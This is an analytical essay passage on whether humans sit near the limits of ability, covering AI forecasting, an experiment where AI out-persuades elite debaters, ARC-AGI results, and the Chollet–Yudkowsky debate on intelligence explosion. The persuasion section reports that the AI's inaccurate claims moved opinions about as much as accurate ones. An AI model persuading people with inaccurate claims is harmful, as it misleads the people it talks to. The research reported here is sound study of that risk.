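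The mistakes that AI forecasters still make are better evidence that forecasting can improve beyond its present level. Telling the Future reports that they cannot open some web pages, sometimes misapply probability, and miss connections that other forecasters see. In half an hour, though, they can do research that would take a person a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If AI matches the best people despite avoidable errors, fixing those errors should make it at least a little better than they are.

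Reeves also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what a low limit in forecasting would mean. He compares such a limit to the one in Candy Land, a children's game decided entirely by the cards. No intelligence could reliably beat a toddler at it, but that isn't evidence about the limits of ability in mathematics or programming.

### Out-persuading debaters and canvassers

The evidence against a human limit is stronger for persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a randomly assigned person or AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

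The table gives each group's effect compared with the control group, and how much larger the AI's effect was.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
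| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their improvement after coaching was too small to rule out chance. The last lead in the table comes from a slightly different analysis, in which the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching. No individual in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

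The AI won by writing more. Its average message had 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a 95 per cent range from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

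The AI, then, argued no better than a champion debater when it was held to human speed. The debaters were limited by how fast they could recall facts and type them, which is closer to a biological limit than to the task limit. But the experiment also slowed them by disabling copy and paste. A team with a stock of prepared paragraphs might have caught up. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction explicitly allows for teams and simple tools, but nobody in these experiments had either.

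In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that friends, doctors or experienced negotiators might be more persuasive, especially face to face.

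*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, counts their predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that are already false or soon will be. That judgment is premature, because their prediction about persuasion concerned getting people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed an earlier experiment, in which people could lose a £20 bonus to charity, as weak evidence because people often give to charity willingly. The same objection applies to a £1 bonus. Researchers may never test the exact prediction, because talking people into seriously harming themselves would be unethical.

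The evidence counts against their more general claim that human persuaders are near the limit. In typed conversations with strangers, an AI shifted opinions by about 50% more than elite debaters did. Narayanan and Kapoor do say it is unclear how much to allow for minor human limitations such as "limited patience". If slow typing counts as one of these, it is hard to say what result would prove them wrong.

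### Predicting children's lives

Some tasks do seem to have a low limit. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used data from a long-running American study to predict six outcomes for families when a child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The organisers held back some of the results to score the predictions.

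Even the best predictions were poor. Compared with guessing the average for everyone, they reduced squared error by about 20 per cent for school grades and material hardship, and by about 5 per cent for the other four outcomes. The typical error for grades was therefore only about 11 per cent smaller (√0.8 ≈ 0.89). A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

The teams' errors depended much more on the family than on the method. Since 160 teams made errors on the same families, a better method is unlikely to help much, which is good evidence of a limit on prediction from these data. Narayanan is one of the paper's many authors, and the result fits his view of prediction.

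But it does not show that the children's lives were unpredictable. The survey could not record a friendship or an illness that began after age nine, and it may have missed important earlier events. The data also had over three times as many variables as families, so the teams may have had too few examples to find complicated patterns. Better methods did not help, but surveying more families or asking better questions might have.

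### Telling a human limit from a limit of method

A tie between people and AI cannot show that either has reached the task limit. The Brier score provides a simple check, because averaging two forecasts always gives

score of the average = average of the two scores − (half the gap between the forecasts)²

If one forecaster says 0.9 and the other says 0.7, their average forecast of 0.8 scores 0.01 better than the two do on average, whether or not the event happens. So if superforecasters and an AI have the same overall score but often disagree by that much, neither is at the limit, because averaging their forecasts would give a better score than either has alone.

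Close agreement between forecasts is harder to interpret. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave 7 and 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10. Averaging the two AI forecasts would gain less than 0.0001. All three may have been close to the best possible answer, or they may have relied on the same evidence and made the same mistake.

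A more informative test is to change the performer's resources. In the persuasion experiments, the AI did better when it could write more and faster, so the debaters had not reached the task's limit. A similar test could give forecasters more time, data or computing power. If very different methods all stopped improving at about the superforecasters' level, that would be strong evidence of a task limit there. A plateau in one kind of AI might only mean that its designers had run out of ideas.

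It is not yet clear whether AI forecasting will level off near the best humans. AI was still improving when it matched superforecasters, so the tie may be as brief as the period in the 1990s when chess programs and champions were evenly matched. Alexander expects to have a good idea of the answer after one more year and a definite answer after two.

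## Chollet's claim that human learning is near the optimum

The limits on forecasting and persuasion apply to particular tasks, but François Chollet, the computer scientist who created the neural-network software library Keras, has described a limit on learning in general. He defines intelligence as efficiency at turning experience into skill, and he thinks this efficiency has a maximum. If people already learn almost as efficiently as possible, a machine might think faster and remember more than we do but could not be much more intelligent.

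### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) set out to define intelligence so that researchers could compare machines with one another and with people. He thinks skill at a fixed task is a poor measure, because engineers can raise a program's skill by giving it more practice or built-in knowledge. In his view, a person who learns a new card game in ten minutes is more intelligent than a program that needs a million games to play equally well.

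In the "Future of AI" chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio between the information a system has about the world, whether innate or from experience, and the range of new situations it can handle.

A guessing game shows why such a ratio has a maximum. Someone picks one of 64 rules at random, and a player tries to identify it by running experiments with yes-or-no results. Each result can at best halve the number of rules left, so the player needs at least six experiments (2⁶ = 64). A player who tests the rules one at a time needs about 32 on average. A player who needs eight is at 75 per cent of maximum efficiency, and a faster brain or larger memory would not lower the minimum of six.

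The claim about humans comes from a social media post by Chollet. The blogger Alex Towell quotes it in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and writes that raising it is less like making a tower taller than like making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly round, any improvement is marginal. Towell takes him to mean that humans are already close to the bound, but in the quoted passage Chollet writes only that improvement becomes marginal "at some point", not that people have reached it. According to Towell, Chollet also argues that people can get most of a machine's advantages in speed, working memory and recall from tools such as calculators, notebooks and databases.

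People need far less data than language models do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Genewein and colleagues mention training collections of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 30,000 times as many. This shows that language models learn inefficiently, but people could still be far from the maximum, just as the best chess players beat every program for decades while falling far short of perfect play.

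Differences between people are also evidence against the claim. If one pupil usually grasps a rule after three examples and a classmate with the same background needs nine, the classmate's efficiency is at most a third of the maximum. The claim could therefore hold only for the fastest learners.

The answer also depends on what counts as an input. Ord notes that a measure of capability per unit of input could count training data, built-in knowledge and computing power. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power could play perfectly from the rules alone. If information is the only input counted, professionals who have studied thousands of games are far below the maximum. If thinking time also counts, people compare much better, but nobody has worked out what the maximum would then be.

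### The 2017 essay and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet had earlier argued, in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that people's surroundings hold them back more than their brains do. He was arguing against the idea that an AI could design a better AI, which would design a better one still, until AIs left humans far behind. Yudkowsky answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In the essay, Chollet claimed that better brains would achieve little in the same surroundings, whereas in Chollet's later post he claimed that brains cannot become much better at learning.

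Chollet argues that a mind works only with the body and upbringing that suit it. A human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to use its eight arms, and children who grow up without human company do not acquire language. Yudkowsky replies that human brains evolved to rely on company because it was reliably present, which does not show that every mind must. Needing some experience also does not mean needing decades of it, since AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human knowledge of Go in three days. That example is stronger evidence about games, where a program can play millions of rounds inside a computer, than about medicine, where researchers have to wait for patients to respond to a treatment.

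Chollet also argued that if problem-solving depended mainly on the brain, people with extraordinary IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and would take over the world. Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's response, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?", but his own reply is that people vary too little for the comparison to mean much. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than average, and it could not have contained a complicated new mechanism. If such a mechanism needs ten genetic parts and half the population carries each one, only about one person in 1,000 has all ten, which is too rare for selection to favour the parts. Similarly, the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets does not show that humans can't build them.

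I think this reply succeeds, because the range of ability within a species does not set the limit for other minds. The reply also doesn't affect Hsu's argument, because he relies on thousands of small effects adding up, which requires no new mechanism.

Chollet also stressed that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers and institutions. Developing AI took a whole civilisation, so he saw no reason to expect a single AI to develop a better AI. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a 1999 online chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people, who voted on each move with advice from four young masters. This is weak evidence because it is only one game, voting is a crude way to combine ideas, and Kasparov had learned from centuries of other people's chess. Still, the game illustrates that large groups can be very bad at pooling their ability.

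Yudkowsky was surprised by Chollet's statement that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in AI research. He imagines researchers who think 1,000 times as fast and have computers, but can't run new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that progress might be only 50 times as fast, since the researchers would often be waiting for computers. Even if it were only five times as fast, brains would still have been a significant bottleneck.

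Finally, Chollet claimed that science makes only linear progress, although each discovery provides tools for the next. He wrote that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years. The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees in Windows on Theory's *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017). He thinks science has accelerated, because quantum physics helped engineers build computers and computers now help physicists. Yudkowsky points to the exponential growth of the world economy, but he broadly accepts Chollet's description of recent science and blames bureaucracy.

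Neither side has a unit for scientific progress, so the answer depends on the choice of scale, as with chess ratings. The number of researchers also changed enormously over the period. The record therefore cannot show how much a more able researcher would add.

### What the ARC-AGI scores measure

Chollet built ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, to test intelligence as he defines it. Each puzzle shows three or four pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge, such as what an object is, and each has its own rule, so memorised answers should not help. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet set up with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop in 2024, runs the test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* defines intelligence essentially as how quickly one can learn new skills.

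At first the results fitted his view of machines. According to Deep Learning with Python, basic language models grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, but their scores rose only from 0 to around 10 per cent. Chollet expects his readers to score above 95 per cent. But in December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. It scored 76 per cent at a cost of about $200 per puzzle, and 88 per cent at more than $20,000. Chollet thought this was more like cracking a code with a supercomputer than fluid reasoning. High scores no longer require enormous spending, however. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 98 per cent at $0.52 per puzzle, a result the foundation verified. In a 2025 post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Chollet stressed how simple the first test was and warned against reading much into a pass.

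ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small interactive games without instructions. Players have to discover what their actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The foundation compares the number of actions a system takes with a baseline from people playing for the first time. Under the rules at release,

score for a level = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. A system that fails to finish scores zero. Beating the baseline earns little or no extra credit, and the total cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a perfect score represents human efficiency.

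The results below come from the foundation's 2026 reports *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The last column converts each score into the number of actions a system would take if it were equally efficient on every level, though a system may finish some levels quickly and fail others.

| Date | System | Score | Actions compared with the human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
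| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 14 times |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 1.8 times |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | 1.3 times |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's features | 99.9% | equal |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other systems. The higher score came from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage what information the model retains during the game. Better handling of memory therefore made the same model a much more efficient learner. This fits Chollet's view that tools can supply memory, but it also makes memory harder to separate from learning efficiency.

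A score of 99.9 per cent does not mean that Astra matches people on Chollet's full definition, because the score counts only actions within the games. Chollet's ratio would also include the vast amount of text and practice that went into training the model.

The scores also cannot measure how far a player could exceed the human level, because they are capped at 100 per cent. In the guessing game, if the human baseline were eight experiments, a player who needed eight and one who needed six would both score 100 per cent. The designers also chose games that ordinary people can solve, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a player is near the limit of possible ability. To test for ability above the human level, researchers would have to remove the cap and add games that the best human players solve slowly or not at all.

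### Whether tools can replace a larger working memory

Towell accepts that people learn from few examples nearly as efficiently as possible, but he does not accept that tools make up for a small working memory. A person can write down 500 variables in a notebook but can think about only around seven at once, by the older estimate that Towell uses. Those 500 variables form 124,750 pairs, and a group of seven contains 21 pairs, so looking at every pair would take almost 6,000 groups. Towell argues that some patterns involve so many variables at once that no small group reveals them. His example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, in which thousands of parts can affect one another.

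Chollet overstates what people cannot do. Suppose a light comes on when an odd number of eight switches are up. Knowing the positions of any seven does not help predict the light, but a child with a pencil can go through all eight and count how many are up. The hard part is guessing that it matters whether the count is odd or even. Notebooks help a great deal in carrying out a method, but less in finding one.

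Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is a human tool. But if every machine counts as a tool, the claim that people with tools are near the limit becomes empty. Genewein and colleagues point out that people could then match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. To rule this out, they compare superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology.

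A larger memory might also have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep abstractions because they can exchange so little information. A machine without that limit may have less need to find simple explanations.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch reaches a conclusion similar to Chollet's in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He starts from Turing's discovery that a single machine, given enough time and memory, can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Deutsch argues that people are comparably universal "explainers", able to create and understand any explanation that any mind could. In his view, claiming that some part of nature will always be beyond human understanding, however much time and memory people have, is no better than appealing to the supernatural. If he is right, an alien or a machine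 could think faster and hold more in mind, but it could not have ideas of a kind that people could never grasp.

The usual reply, like Bostrom's point about unlimited paper and time, is that universality doesn't account for the resources a computation requires. A person working at one step per second would need about 32 million years to carry out the 10¹⁵ steps that a computer can do in one second.

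Methods matter as well as speed. Sorting a million names by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good method takes about 20 million. Two minds with the same speed and memory could differ that much if one had better methods. Deutsch could reply that a method is an idea people can learn, as Go professionals learned from programs. But somebody has to find the method first, and the professionals still lose to the programs.

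Deutsch may be right about what people could eventually understand, though this is hard to test, because people might not recognise an explanation that was beyond them. Even if he is right, there would still be a lot of room for improvement in practice, since a mind a million times faster than ours could do a century of thinking in less than an hour.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

Chollet's essay and Towell's reply to the later post both rely on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made well known in the 1990s. According to these theorems, every method performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Three coin flips, for example, have eight possible sequences. If all eight are equally likely, the third flip is as likely to be heads as tails whatever the first two were, so every method of predicting it is right half the time.

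Chollet concluded from this that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and Towell that human learning must be poor at problems evolution did not prepare us for. Neither conclusion follows, because almost all "possible problems" are pure noise, in which past observations don't help predict future ones. In the real world they often do. For example, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times will probably land heads again.

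MIRI's reply compares several ways of predicting coin flips. Always giving heads a 73 per cent chance is ideal for one particular coin. Laplace's rule of succession works for a coin with any bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the chance of heads as

(*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next flip a 5/6 probability of heads. But if a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, the rule settles at a probability of about 1/3 for heads on every flip, while a person soon predicts each flip correctly. Each of these predictors handles a wider range of patterns than the one before, and Yudkowsky points out that none of them has to do much worse than guessing when the flips are random. A mind could therefore outperform people at every problem that matters to them without contradicting the no-free-lunch theorems.

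The theorems do imply that a learner must start with assumptions about the world, and that "optimal" means optimal given those assumptions. In the guessing game, a player who knows in advance that two of the 64 rules are far more likely than the rest will often need only one or two experiments.

### The Legg–Hutter measure and AIXI

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence in 2007 that makes such assumptions explicit. It adds up how well an agent would do in every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simple ones:

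intelligence = sum of 2^(−*K*) × *V* over all environments

Here *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and *V* is the agent's expected reward there, which can be scaled from 0 to 1. An environment whose program is ten bits longer than another's gets 1/1,024 of the weight.

Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Agent A earns 0.9, 0.5 and 0 in them, for a weighted total of about 0.288. Agent B earns 0.6, 0.8 and 1, for a weighted total of about 0.281. A scores slightly higher because it does better in the simplest environment, but with equal weights B would score much higher.

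Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score by definition. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. These include experiments when the knowledge gained is likely to bring enough reward later. According to Genewein and colleagues, its prediction method, Solomonoff induction, makes the fewest mistakes on average over all computable environments. Chollet is therefore right that learning from data has an upper bound.

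Nobody can use this bound to show that people are close to it. No computer can run AIXI or calculate the Legg–Hutter score exactly, partly because, as Turing proved, no program can determine whether every other program will eventually stop. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure *K*. Changing the language alters *K* by no more than a fixed amount. This hardly matters after enough data, but it can decide the result after three examples, and people are supposed to be near the optimum when learning from only a few examples.

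Genewein and colleagues use the measure to support the idea of a continuum, on which a machine as able as the median human comes well below one that outperforms large groups of experts, and AIXI is at the far end. They do not calculate a score for any system. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AIs count, because programs can run faster, remember more, copy themselves and share what they learn. But Chollet could accept all of this and still maintain that the conversion ratio has little room to rise.

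### Ord's six ceilings

Ord lists six ceilings that could stop a self-improving AI. Most have a human counterpart, so the list helps show which limit each writer means.

| Ceiling | Ord's explanation | Related position |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an optimal reasoner needs experiments, can lose an unbalanced game and cannot predict some chaotic systems | Chollet's later claim, as Towell reads it, puts people near this ceiling. For Deutsch, people can already understand anything any mind could. Narayanan and Kapoor put trained people near it in forecasting. |
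| Intelligence per unit of resource | The solar system has one star out of 200 billion in the galaxy | None of these writers puts people near it. |
| Type of hardware | The best silicon chip may be far below the physical limit | Hofman puts the brain near the limit for neurons. Deutsch allows machines more speed and memory. |
| Type of algorithm | The best neural network may be far below the best use of the same computing power | Yudkowsky expects better methods of thinking than the human ones. |
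| Training data | Some skills require information that nobody has recorded | Chollet's 2017 essay blames a broader version of this, the whole environment. |
| Earlier limits | The starting system may have flaws that stop progress sooner | Bostrom thinks humans are barely clever enough for civilisation. |

On this reading, Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to. Even if people learned from examples about as efficiently as possible, machines could still far surpass them by using better hardware and by finding better methods without new data. The two would still disagree about how much such a machine could achieve, since Chollet predicts in his essay that the rest of the world would slow it down.

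The second ceiling is the easiest to quantify. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physics requires to erase one bit of information, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts could in principle erase nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. By rough estimates, between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ signals cross its synapses, the junctions between neurons, each second. Each signal does more than erase one bit, but the brain would be near this limit only if each signal were equivalent to at least several hundred thousand erasures.
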